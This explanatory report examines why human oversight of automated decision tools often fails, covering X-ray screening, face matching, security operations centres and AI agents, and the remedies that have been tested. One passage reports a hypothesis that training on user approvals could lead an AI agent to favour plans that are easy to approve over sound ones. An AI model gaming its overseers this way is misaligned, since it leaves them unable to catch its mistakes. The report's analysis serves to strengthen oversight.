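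Under the original Act, Article 14 would apply to these systems from 2 August 2026. A postponement that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 would delay this to 2 December 2027 at the latest. The original Act also gives public authorities until August 2030 to make older systems comply, and allows until the end of 2030 for the EU's own large border and migration databases.

### Green's criticism

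In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies from around the world. Some prohibit decisions based solely on an algorithm, some stress that officials are free to disagree with it, and others require officials' involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that all of these policies assume people can judge an algorithm's output well and correct its mistakes, and that the evidence contradicts this assumption.

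Green also thinks the oversight policies do harm. A government can defend a flawed tool by pointing to the person who checks it, and that person may then take the blame for the tool's errors. He would reverse the burden of proof, so that an agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all, then show by experiment that its proposed form of oversight works. It would have to submit both the justification and the evidence to public review before using the algorithm.

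The passport and face-matching experiments support Green's main point. So do the cases from several places where police relied on a match alone although their rules forbade it. Article 14's duty to make overseers aware of automation bias looks especially weak, since Fysh and Bindemann's participants followed labels they had been told to ignore.

Defenders of human oversight can reply that Green treats different kinds of checks as the same. A reviewer who only compares the two faces again uses much the same evidence as the software, usually less well, while an investigator who asks for the order records uses evidence the software didn't have. He doesn't need to understand the algorithm, or even be good with faces, to discover that the suspect was at work 300 miles away. Passenger data reviewers also reject most of the matches they see. Removing the person would not have helped Dillon or Osorio,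 whose arrests resulted from too little checking.

This reply is convincing for checks that bring in independent evidence. It suggests that lawmakers could write better rules by specifying what the reviewer must find, such as a record that places the suspect near the crime, instead of requiring only that someone review the match. The reply is much less convincing for risk scores based on patterns, where often no such record exists. Green's demand for experimental proof seems right for those scores, although an agency would struggle to run a convincing experiment if it can't establish which passengers were dangerous.

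## Loss of skill, awareness and the sense of control

An investigator who asks a restaurant for its order records, or an analyst who searches the logs without an alert, needs the skill to work without the tool and the belief that the effort is worthwhile. Both may weaken after months or years of supervising a tool. Researchers have measured the loss of skill in cockpits, control-room simulations and hospitals, but hardly at all in security work. The evidence on willingness to intervene is more indirect and includes experiments on dogs.

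### Out of the loop

After a machine has been doing the work, pilots and plant operators are often less aware of what is happening and slower to take over. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) gives the example of a Boeing 747 over the Pacific whose autopilot compensated for a failing engine. The pilots didn't realise how far the aircraft was out of balance until the autopilot stopped compensating. The aircraft fell thousands of feet before they regained control.

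Endsley and Kiris tested the problem in 1995 with a navigation task and an expert system, a program that recommends decisions by applying rules. They compared five levels of automation. Participants made every decision themselves at the lowest level, and the program decided without them at the highest. At the three levels between, the program made suggestions, asked for approval, or went ahead unless the participant objected. The program then failed, and participants had to decide alone.

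After the automation failed, people who had worked with full automation took longer to make decisions than those who had worked by hand. They also had poorer situation awareness, which is the grasp of what is happening and what it means. They could report the basic facts about as well as the others but understood them less well. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from actively working on the information to passively receiving it. If so, an analyst whose software closes most alerts could lose her sense of what is normal on the network even if she sees every alert it closes.

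Kaber and Endsley describe a follow-up in which 30 students had to eliminate coloured boxes before they reached the centre of a screen. The computer took over different parts of the task at ten levels of automation, and at random moments it returned full control to the students for a minute. In normal operation, students eliminated the most boxes when they chose the targets themselves and the computer helped to carry out their choices. But *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), also by Endsley and Kaber, reports that people recovered less well from a failure if the computer had been carrying out the actions for them.

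### Does more automation mean a harder fall?

Onnasch and colleagues looked for this trade-off in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. They ranked the degrees, ranked the results, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A value of +1 means a measure always rose with more automation, and −1 means it always fell.

| Measure | Experiments | Average agreement with degree of automation |
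|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

Researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls farther. It seemed to be strongest when automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. In the six experiments that spanned this change, the figure for performance after a breakdown was −0.90, but only two of them measured it, and both came from members of the team that did the meta-analysis. It is plausible that the effect is strongest at this point, but the evidence is thin.

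Most of the 18 experiments used students. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested experienced operators on realistic tasks in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear control room and found no trade-off. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that such null results neither confirm nor refute the pattern. Jamieson and Skraaning saw no reason to dismiss the results and suspected that the effect is trivially small outside the laboratory. In another reply, they doubted that experiments on simple systems can predict how people perform with complex ones, because the two differ in kind. Research on partly automated cars is also inconsistent. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports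 that some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more when the system was on, but others did not.

The trade-off probably exists for simple tasks, but it is uncertain for experienced people doing complex ones. A screener's job is closer to the simple tasks because she makes one short decision after another. An analyst reconstructing an intrusion is more like the nuclear operators.

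A detector that draws a frame around a suspicious object only analyses information. A rule that sends every framed bag for a search also selects the action, so it crosses the boundary between the two that Onnasch and colleagues identified. Screeners under such a rule might get less practice at judging suspicious objects and do worse when the detector is out of order. This possible loss of skill has to be weighed against the benefit of searching bags whose true alarms screeners now dismiss.

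### Skills that fade without use

An operator can regain awareness by catching up with events, but rebuilding a lost skill takes longer. The two problems are easy to confuse because either can slow an operator who has to take over from the tool. To measure skill loss, researchers have to test how well people do the task without the tool, before and after a period of using it.

Some of the best recent evidence comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel by camera. The tool marks possible growths on the live video, much as a detector frames part of an X-ray image. After its introduction, doctors did some examinations with the tool and some without it, and the researchers analysed only those without it.

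In the three months before the tool arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, when examining patients without its help, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients, a fall of about a fifth.

The study was observational, so other changes may have contributed. The patients were not the same people, and the centres became busier during the study. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. The doctors may instead have become used to waiting for the tool's marks and searched less thoroughly without them. They might correct that habit quickly, but its effect on patients would be the same as that of lost skill.

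Skills do not all fade equally when they go unused. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with some automatic systems switched off. The pilots could still scan instruments and control the aircraft mostly well, even though many rarely practised these skills. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flying requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and working out which step came next. If security work is similar, an analyst who has relied on automated triage for a year may still be able to use her search tools but be worse at deciding what to search for.

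No comparable study of screeners or analysts seems to exist. Screeners who examine every image keep practising even when a detector is on, so their skills should fade less than those of colleagues who see only flagged bags.

### Approving an AI agent's actions

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, programs that carry out a task in many steps with little direction, and concludes that "oversight degrades the overseer". Nobody can list in advance everything an agent might do wrong, so somebody has to watch it work. That person has to follow a fast stream of plans and actions while pursuing her own goal. The more work she hands over, the less often she looks for evidence, considers other explanations or does the task herself, and she needs those same abilities to catch the agent's mistakes.

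They add that the damage could spread to the agent. If developers treat users' approvals as a sign of success, and tired users approve anything that reads smoothly, training may favour plans that are easy to approve over plans that are sound. They present this loop as a possibility and give no measured example.

This is a position paper with no new data. The studies it cites mostly concern people who did a task with AI rather than people who checked an AI's work. They include the Polish colonoscopy study and an experiment in which people who wrote essays with a chatbot showed weaker connectivity between brain regions. Other studies found that software developers took shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent would do what its plan described. These results make the argument plausible, but none of the studies followed overseers for months to see whether checking had made them worse at it.

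Mitchell and colleagues dispute the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent asks her to authorise actions within a plan that is already running. They also think agents are improving too fast for people to adapt.

The evidence on repeated requests for approval is better. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid software testers. Once in each tester's session, the researchers replaced a request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being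 evaluated but not on what.

Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the command. About 17% rejected it early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length.

Anthropic has an interest in this result, because it was replacing the requests with that check. The testers were also working on code that wasn't theirs, in a test environment where little could go wrong. The later figure may be partly a selection effect, if the people who reached 50 requests were those who clicked fastest. Even so, 17% is a poor result for people who had seen few requests, and fatigue can't explain it. The low-prevalence effect may explain some of the later fall, since by then each tester had seen dozens of harmless commands in a row. A decline within one session is also weak evidence of a lasting loss of skill, which is what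 most concerns Mitchell and colleagues.

### Learned helplessness

An operator may keep her skills but stop using them because she believes her checks make no difference. The best-known psychological account of this passivity is learned helplessness.

In 1967 Seligman and Maier restrained dogs in a harness and gave them electric shocks. One group could end each shock by pressing a panel with their heads. A second group received shocks of the same length, but pressing the panel did nothing, and a third group received no shocks. The next day, the researchers put each dog in a box where it could escape a shock by jumping over a barrier. Six of the eight dogs that had lacked control failed to escape on at least nine of ten trials, compared with one of the eight unshocked dogs and none of the dogs that had been able to end the shocks. The first two groups had suffered the same amount of pain,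 so the difference had to come from control. Seligman and Maier concluded that the passive dogs had learned that nothing they did mattered.

*Learned Helplessness at Fifty* (2016) reversed this explanation on the basis of later brain research, mostly in rats. In its revised account, passivity is the unlearned response to prolonged harm and depends on a cluster of brainstem cells that suppresses attempts to escape. An animal can, however, learn that it has control. When it does, part of the prefrontal cortex inhibits those cells, and the animal keeps trying to escape. Animals that have once had control are also less likely to become passive when they later face harm they can't control.

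The original account of learned helplessness suggests that a screener would become passive because she had learned that her checks were useless. The newer account suggests that she would need some experience of success to stay active, not just an absence of discouragement. But both accounts explain reactions to severe and lasting harm. A false alarm is only a nuisance, and a screener who clears it carelessly is not failing to escape pain. The dog experiments can suggest hypotheses about operators, but they can't show that operators are helpless.

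### The sense of agency

Automation may have a milder effect on people's sense of agency, the feeling that their own action caused an event. People are not very good at reporting this feeling, so some researchers measure it through the perception of time. Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras (2002) had people press a key that produced a tone a quarter of a second later. The participants judged the key press to be about 15 milliseconds later than it was and the tone about 46 milliseconds earlier. When a magnetic pulse to the brain made the finger twitch involuntarily, the twitch and the tone seemed further apart than they were. The apparent shortening of the interval after a voluntary action is called intentional binding, and many researchers take a stronger effect to mean a stronger sense of agency.

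Berberian and colleagues (2012) used this measure in a flight simulator. Participants had to avoid other aircraft at four levels of automation, from choosing and entering a manoeuvre themselves to having the computer do both. They then estimated the time between the action and a signal that reported the outcome. As automation increased, participants rated their own control lower and gave longer time estimates, which suggests they felt less like the cause of the outcome.

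Researchers disagree about what intentional binding measures. Buehner and Humphreys (2009) argued that events seem closer together in time whenever people believe that one caused the other. Buehner later found the effect even when a machine pressed the key, so the effect did not require an intention. Other experiments found little relation between the strength of binding and people's ratings of their own agency.

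Berberian and colleagues' conclusion does not depend entirely on this dispute, because the ratings changed in the same direction as the time estimates. But the participants' weaker sense of control at the higher levels of automation was accurate, because they did contribute less. To find out whether operators feel more helpless than they are, researchers need to measure how much an operator actually contributes.

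### The operator's real share

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose such a measure. It is based on entropy, which expresses how uncertain an outcome is. If *Z* is the action finally taken and *Y* is the tool's verdict, then

operator's share = H(*Z* | *Y*) / H(*Z*)

H(*Z*) is the uncertainty about the operator's action before the tool's verdict is known, and H(*Z* | *Y*) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. An operator's share is 0 if she always copies the tool, since no uncertainty remains, and 1 if she ignores it. The scale between 0 and 1 is not linear. If a tool flags half of all cases and an operator follows it nine times out of ten, whatever its verdict, her share is 47%, because her occasional departures are hard to predict.

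If the operator makes the best use of the tool, her share depends mainly on how good she and the tool each are. In Douer and Meyer's calculations, it drops below 20% when the tool's sensitivity (d′) is more than twice hers, and is close to zero when the tool's sensitivity is more than three times hers. This holds even if she makes the final decision in every case.

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) tested these predictions. Sixty students played quality inspectors who decided from the length of a rectangle whether a product was defective. The researchers varied how hard the rectangles were to tell apart, and each student worked with a weak tool and an accurate one.

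| Student's d′ | Tool's d′ | Ideal share | Actual share | d′ together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 69% | 77% | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% | 2.0 |
| 2.3 | 1 | 87% | 85% | 2.1 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% | 2.6 |

Students who had the harder rectangles and the accurate tool should have relied almost entirely on the tool. Their share of the influence on the result was almost four times the ideal, and they did worse than the tool would have done alone, as did people in the experiments with dots and knives. A large share therefore shows that the operator influenced the result, but not whether they improved it.

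The screeners who searched for bombs in electronics are a clearer example. They missed nearly half of the bombs, even though they had about 97% of the control over their verdicts. This share is calculated from the rates at which they accepted framed and unframed images of devices in trays, excluding images with guns or knives.

Students judged their own contributions fairly accurately. On a seven-point scale, those given the harder rectangles rated their contribution at 4.3 with the weak tool and 2.5 with the accurate one. After rescaling, the ratings in all four conditions were close to the measured contributions.

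The operator's share also depends on the tool's threshold. Douer and Meyer calculated what should happen if the accurate tool's designers were much more afraid of missing a defect than the operator was. Their tool would catch 99.6% of defects but also flag 65% of good products. The ideal share of a student with a d′ of 1 would then rise from 12% to 73%, though neither she nor the tool had become better at telling defective products from good ones. For the same reason, an explosives detector that regulators have made cautious leaves its operator more to decide.

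### Helpless, or saving effort?

An operator who has stopped checking may believe that she can't affect anything, or she may have worked out that checking is rarely worth the effort. If checking starts to matter, an operator who is saving effort would probably begin again, while one who feels helpless would stay passive.

Saving effort explains most of the available evidence better than helplessness does. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code approve 97% of requests to run a command but reject 39% of the agent's plans, so they have evidently not given up on influencing it. Some of those rejections must reflect taste, such as a preference for a different design, so they don't prove that users check plans for danger. Screeners also adjust to how common threats are, and they dismiss false alarms more often than true ones. However, none of these studies included a question about whether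 people felt helpless, and a person could feel helpless on some tasks and not on others.

Saving effort can be reasonable for an operator and still be bad for security. In the earlier illustration of one bomb in 100,000 bags, the detector missed one bomb for about every 364,000 bags that it left unframed. If a screener could find 40% of these missed bombs by looking at each unframed bag for three seconds longer, she would find one more bomb for every 910,000 unframed bags, which would take about 760 extra hours of work. An airport should readily accept that extra work, but the screener has to make the effort on every unframed bag and will probably never see the result.

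### Penalties and blame

Employers and courts can change this calculation by how they treat mistakes. If an operator follows the tool and is wrong, she can point to the tool. If she overrules it and is wrong, the decision was hers alone. Let *A* be the penalty she expects for wrongly accepting the tool's verdict and *O* the penalty for wrongly overriding it. To keep her expected penalty as low as possible, she should override only if

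chance that the tool is wrong > *O* / (*O* + *A*).

If an operator faces equal penalties for wrongly overriding the tool and wrongly accepting its decision, she should override whenever she thinks the tool is more likely wrong than right. If the penalty for a wrong override is nine times as large, she should wait until she is 90% sure the tool is wrong. An organisation could therefore lead operators to approve the tool's decisions routinely without telling them to defer to it.

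The clearest measurements again come from medicine. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked about 2,000 American adults to judge, as jurors would, a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient after advice from an AI system. Participants judged doctors more favourably for accepting advice to give the standard treatment than for rejecting it, but doctors who rejected advice to give an unusual treatment gained no similar advantage.

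It is unclear how often security employers punish overrides. Screeners in the experiments faced no such penalty, which may be one reason they dismissed so many true alarms. At work, fear of blame could make screeners follow alarms more, but also trust the detector more when it raises no alarm, since missing a bomb is easier to excuse if the detector missed it too. The companies that passed many alarms to their customers to be on the safe side were probably responding to a similar incentive.

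Following the tool doesn't always protect the operator. Elish (2019) coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed for a failure she had little control over. Like the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. After one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors did not charge the company, but the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was partly to blame because she had been looking at her phone, but her job was to watch a system that almost never required her to intervene, and decades of research had shown that people do this badly.

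Douer and Meyer describe a related problem, in which an organisation makes someone responsible for a result without giving her the authority to affect it. An analyst who is allowed to report an intrusion but not to disconnect the machine could be in this position. Even with full authority, she may have little influence if the tool is much better than she is. Douer and Meyer warn that holding such a person responsible exposes her to unfair legal liability and may lead her to blame herself.

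Their measure can't be used to determine who was at fault in one case, because it averages over many decisions and doesn't distinguish good influence from bad. The detective who faces personal liability for Osorio's arrest may have followed nearly every match the software gave him, which would make his average share very small. He could still have looked for other evidence before he applied that match to a man who had never been in the bank.

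## Which remedies have worked in tests

Organisations can change what operators see, when they see it, how they train and which cases reach them. Researchers have tested many of these changes, though mostly for two hours or less and with people who don't do security work. Some remedies helped people catch the tool's mistakes but also made them reject more of its correct verdicts, so a useful test has to measure both effects.

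### Graded alarms and stricter alarms

A yes/no alarm shows only that the tool's confidence has passed a threshold. A graded alarm also shows how high that confidence is, so the operator can follow the high-confidence alarms and spend her time on the less certain ones.

In *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, Zhou compared yes/no and graded alarms in a simulated subway checkpoint. Eighteen graduate students had nine seconds to search each X-ray image for guns, knives, scissors and cutters, which appeared in 30% of the images. The yes/no alarm showed "Danger" or "Safe", and the graded alarm added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for less certain verdicts. Each student used both formats at a single accuracy level, with the tool right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, so each level had only six students.

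With the yes/no alarm, the students' sensitivity (d′) was about 1.8, 2.4 and 2.8 at the three levels, higher than the tool's own 1.05, 1.68 and 2.56. With the graded alarm and the 90% tool, their sensitivity was only 1.87, far below the tool's 2.56. The formats did not differ significantly at the two lower levels.

Zhou concludes that graded alarms suit less accurate tools and yes/no alarms suit more accurate ones. But the poor result at 90% is hard to explain. Only about 16 images in 100 carried one of the two in-between messages. A student who followed every "Danger" and "Safe" and guessed on those 16 would have reached a d′ of about 2.4. The students must therefore have overruled many confident verdicts, perhaps because the extra messages confused them, as Zhou suggests. With six people, one or two unusual participants could also account for much of the poor result.

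Earlier experiments in Berlin favoured graded alarms. In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk had 44 students run a simulated chemical plant. A tool checked 100 containers, of which 30 were faulty, and the students decided which to repair while also doing sums. They couldn't inspect the containers, so the alarm was their only evidence. Students with graded alarms made fewer wrong decisions, and four levels worked better than three. The gain came from fewer needless repairs, while the number of faulty containers they missed did not fall significantly.

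Most students with the four-level alarm acted on the top two levels and ignored the lowest warning, as if they had a yes/no alarm with a higher threshold. Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (*Do we really need more stages?*, 2019) therefore tested a yes/no alarm with a higher threshold on another group of students, and it worked better than both graded versions. The table gives approximate results, calculated from how often each type of alert was right and how often students acted on it. The last row comes from the 2019 experiment and the others from the earlier one.

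| Alarm | Alerts acted on | Faulty containers missed (of 30) | Good containers repaired (of 70) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no, low threshold | 38 of 68 | 14 | 22 |
| Three levels | 28 of 68 | 12 | 10 |
| Four levels | 29 of 68 | 10 | 9 |
| Yes/no, higher threshold | 34 of 34 | 7 | 11 |

The stricter alarm failed to flag about seven faulty containers, and the low-threshold alarm failed to flag one. But the students missed fewer faulty containers with the stricter alarm, because they followed it every time. About 69% of its alarms were true, compared with 43% for the low-threshold alarm. In an earlier experiment by Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 8% of people acted on nearly every alarm when 50% of the alarms were true, and 90% did when 90% were true.

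A higher threshold would help much less where threats are rare. The explosives detector has a 75% hit rate and a 9% false alarm rate. If 4.2% of bags held a bomb, raising the threshold until 69% of its alarms were true would cut its hit rate to about 31%. If one bag in 100,000 held a bomb, raising the threshold until just half of the alarms were true would leave it catching about three of every million bombs. Airports would probably gain more from searching every bag that sets off an alarm. A higher threshold is more promising for a SOC whose rules flag common problems.

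### Deciding before seeing the verdict

An operator who commits to an answer before she sees the tool's verdict has to assess the evidence on her own. If the verdict then differs from hers, she has a reason to look again. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function, an interruption that makes people think before they accept an answer.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such interruptions on 199 people online. For each photographed meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation at once. Others had to click a button to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or give their own answer first, which they could change once the suggestion appeared.

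| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The interruptions more than tripled correct answers on meals where the AI was wrong, but people with no AI still did much better on those meals. Overall accuracy barely changed. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, the figures imply that accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than waiting.

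Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and those who liked or trusted the system most tended to do worst when it was wrong. An airport that asked its screeners which version they preferred could therefore choose the more dangerous one. How much a forced wait slows the work depends on the job. Thirty seconds would add a tenth to the time spent on a five-minute alert, but it is about eight times as long as a screener normally spends on a bag.

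*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) compared showing people an AI assessment before and after they made their own judgement, in a setting closer to risk scoring. In the first of two experiments, 150 people in Spain judged three defendants from witness statements, with an AI assessment that was wrong for the last defendant. Wrong assessments reduced accuracy most when participants saw them before giving their own judgement.

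The experiments imitated RisCanvi, a system that rates how likely prisoners in Catalonia are to reoffend. Officials see its rating and then confirm or change it, without first recording their own. According to research cited by Agudo and colleagues, officials disagree with the system only 3.2% of the time, although just 18% of the prisoners it classes as high risk reoffend. The first figure covers all ratings and the second only the high ones, so we can't tell from them how many wrong ratings officials confirm. Still, asking officials for their own rating first would be an easy change to test.

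Experts may respond differently. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings each. Those who had to make a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. They took no longer than the others, but they rarely changed their first answer, found the AI less useful and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI.

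The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, so they lost some accuracy by judging independently. Seeing the AI's answer first helped only slightly, because they then accepted more of its mistakes. People may stick to their first answers because they are confident in them. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale cut the odds of switching to the AI's answer by 42%, though this was an unplanned analysis of only 27 people.

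The remedy does not always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In baggage screening, Boskemper and colleagues found that the timing of the tool's verdict made little difference.

Deciding before seeing the algorithm's answer seems most useful for people who review face matches, because they have the photographs in front of them and their main task is to reject lookalikes. It seems less useful for screeners with a good detector, because they already dismiss too many true alarms. Neither idea seems to have been tested in the field.

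### Evidence instead of a verdict

Designers can also leave the decision to the operator by having the tool show only evidence, without a verdict. In a SOC, a language model could explain what a suspicious command does and let the analyst judge whether it is part of an attack.

In *LLMs in the SOC*, Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) followed 45 analysts at eSentire, a company that monitors other organisations' networks. The analysts sent 3,090 queries to GPT-4 during their normal work between May 2023 and March 2024. About 31% of the queries concerned computer commands, often asking what a command did. Another 22% asked for help with writing, such as rewording an incident report, and 11% concerned code. Most exchanges were short. The analysts used the model mainly to understand pieces of evidence and made the final decisions themselves. Singh and colleagues advise that investigation tools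 present evidence rather than recommendations.

The study shows that analysts will use a model this way, but not that doing so improves their decisions. It had no comparison group and did not measure whether the model's answers or the analysts' verdicts were correct. The analysts may also have had little choice in how they used the model. It had no access to the SOC's systems, and company rules kept confidential data out of the queries, so it lacked much of the information needed for a verdict. All the participants were volunteers. Thirty-four used the model only lightly, while one sent about 600 queries.

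A model's explanation of a command is only partial evidence. Analysts who can read the command can check the explanation against it, but others have to trust the model or look the command up. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking took less effort than doing the task alone.

Few tests have measured results. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* describes Microsoft's trial of its own security assistant with 149 novices. The assistant made them about 26% faster and 7% more accurate. These averages don't show how the novices did when the assistant was wrong.

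*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) cites a test with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. Analysts who wrote summaries with a model's help could save effort and produce more readable text, but when the model wrote alone, it often left out critical details or made errors. Omissions are a particular problem for oversight because a reader can question a false statement but may never notice a missing detail.

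Practitioners seem to want a similar limit. Most of the 25 people interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) welcomed language models for reports and summaries but rejected them for detecting attacks and analysing incidents. Over-reliance was one of their main worries.

### Practising on the tool's mistakes

Warning people that a tool can fail seems to help little while they are using it. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports an experiment in which participants classified samples of dark and light cells, with or without a simulated AI that gave wrong advice when 60% of the cells were dark. On those samples, the error rate was 32% for people who used the AI after a warning, 35% for people who used it without one, and 4% for people who had no AI. In a second phase, the same groups' error rates were 15%, 24% and 6%. The warning may therefore have kept people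 from adopting the AI's mistake as their own.

Experiencing a tool's failures during training works better than only being warned about them. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained 24 people to run a simulated process plant with a tool that diagnosed faults. Those who saw the tool give wrong diagnoses during training later checked more of the data before accepting its advice. This experience reduced their complacency but did not remove it.

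Organisations can also plant wrong verdicts from the tool in everyday work, a method Zerilli and colleagues call catch trials. Threat image projection already tests whether screeners notice threats, and catch trials would test whether they notice the tool's errors. However, the planted errors may make operators distrust a good tool. If a tool is wrong once in 100 cases and trainers plant five more errors, operators see six times its real error rate. Trainers should therefore tell operators the real rate and reveal each planted error afterwards. Zerilli and colleagues consider the method promising but want more research before anyone bases rules on it.

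A related remedy is to make operators more willing to check the system's output. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found less automation bias among people held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. In their 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey did not consider this evidence conclusive. Accountability could make operators defer more to the system unless employers penalise wrong acceptances as well as wrong overrides.

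The best evidence for manual practice comes from a flight simulation. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) had people watch an automated engine display while they did two other tasks. Participants who took over the engine task for ten minutes midway through the experiment later detected more automation failures than those who never took over. This suggests that short spells of manual work restore attention, but it doesn't show that they preserve skill over months.

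No comparable trial of screeners or analysts seems to exist. An airport could run one with recorded images, so that passengers would keep the detector's protection while screeners practised. Rotation is also untested as a way to preserve skill. Airports rotate screeners to keep them alert, but a screener who moves from one automated lane to another gets no manual practice.

### Dividing the work

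Training can't help much if the operator has no evidence against which to judge the tool. In that case, Zerilli and colleagues would reconsider how the work is divided. They argue that a tool should take over a high-stakes decision only if it is clearly better at it than a human expert. They think complacency hardly matters once the tool makes far fewer mistakes than a person would. A weaker tool can still assist a person who does the whole job herself. They also suggest splitting a decision into parts and giving each part entirely to the person or the machine.

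This rule is an inference from earlier research, and nobody seems to have tested it directly. Zerilli and colleagues illustrate the division of work with New Zealand's public accident insurer, which planned to let software approve simple claims but never decline one. Staff would decide the rest. A mistake by the software could cost the insurer money but could not deprive an injured person of cover.

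For security tools that close routine cases, the dangerous mistake is wrongly approving a case. A safer design would let a detector send a bag for a search but not clear it.

Zhou also tried a format that hid every image the tool labelled "Safe". Students with the 90% tool rated this format highest for trust, while those with the 70% tool found it unacceptable. But even the 90% tool would have hidden three of every 30 forbidden items, and Zhou did not compare detection in this format with the others.

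A SOC that closes alerts automatically can have analysts recheck a random sample. This catches common mistakes much better than rare ones. Suppose software closes 5,000 alerts a day and one in 10,000 of them comes from a real attack. An analyst who rechecks 100 a day will find about one of these attacks every 100 days and miss the other 49. Even 300 checks without an error show only that the error rate is probably below 1%. So the SOC also needs to stage harmless attacks and see whether the software closes the alerts they trigger.

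Second checks work only if they are independent. People who share a monitoring task, with a machine or with each other, tend to put in less effort, according to Parasuraman and Manzey's review. But combining independent judgements can greatly improve accuracy. Phillips and colleagues (2018) had forensic face examiners rate 20 difficult pairs of photographs, then averaged their ratings with those of other examiners or of algorithms. One examiner combined with the best algorithm was more accurate than two examiners combined. The examiners never saw the algorithm's ratings, so they could not be influenced by them.

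The main objection to removing the operator when the tool is better than she is is that she may catch different threats. The experiments by Huegli and colleagues suggest that a screener would find most of the bombs with visible parts that a detector missed, but few of those hidden in electronics inside full bags. A comparison of average accuracy would not show this. Without her, a smuggler who discovers a gap in the software could also exploit it at every checkpoint that uses the same version.

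Managers now rely largely on judgement to answer these questions. In *Navigating Autonomy*, Roch, Sievers and colleagues (2024) interviewed 27 security experts, who weighed their trust in an AI tool, the type of task, the benefits and the risks when they considered how much the tool should do alone. Managers could decide better if they knew how well their own staff and tools performed together.

### Testing the operator and the tool together

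An organisation can measure this with a fairly short procedure:

1. Collect cases with known answers. Include threats that the tool misses and harmless cases that it flags, preferably from its real errors, since invented ones may be easier to spot.
2. Run the tool alone on all the cases.
3. Have one group of operators judge the cases without the tool and a similar group judge them with it. Mix the cases into ordinary work at normal speed, and keep threats as rare as the test allows.
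4. For the group with the tool, count how often operators accept its wrong verdicts and how often they reject its correct ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls these over-reliance and under-reliance. Count them separately for alarms and silence.
5. Compare the hit rate, false alarm rate and time per case for the tool alone, the operators alone and the two together.
6. Repeat the test after a software update or a change of threshold, and again after several months of use.

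The test needs many tool errors. If operators catch half of the threats the tool misses, 100 independent judgements give a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Four judgements give a margin of nearly 50 points, and each screener in the 2022 experiment saw four unframed bombs. Answers from the same person or about the same image are not fully independent, so the real margins are wider.

If operators using the tool do better than either alone, the organisation has good reason to keep both. If the tool does best alone, the operators' overrides are doing more harm than good, and the organisation should limit them or give operators better evidence. If the operators do best alone, the organisation should withdraw or replace the tool.

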